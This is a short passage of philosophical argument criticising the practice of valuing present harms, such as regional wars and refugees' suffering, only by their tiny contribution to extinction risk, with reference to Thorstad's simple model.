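Treating these harms only as routes to larger ones makes their ranking depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. If a regional war raises the risk of extinction by one in a million, the added risk counts as much as a million deaths. If it raises the risk by one in a billion, the added risk counts as much as 1,000 deaths. Nobody could determine by studying wars which figure is right, yet the war's rank could depend entirely on which one the analyst chose.

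A particular project may also reduce extinction risk by only a tiny amount. In Thorstad's simple model, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of human life. With 8 billion people alive, that is less than one year of one person's life, so lifting a single family out of poverty could do more good.

A moral objection remains even if the probabilities are known. A family that flees a war has a claim to help whether or not the war could lead to human extinction. If the family's suffering mattered only because it could lead to permanent catastrophe, a government that had ruled out any permanent effect would have no reason to help. The government could avoid this conclusion by counting the harm to people in the war zone in full and listing the risk of permanent catastrophe separately.
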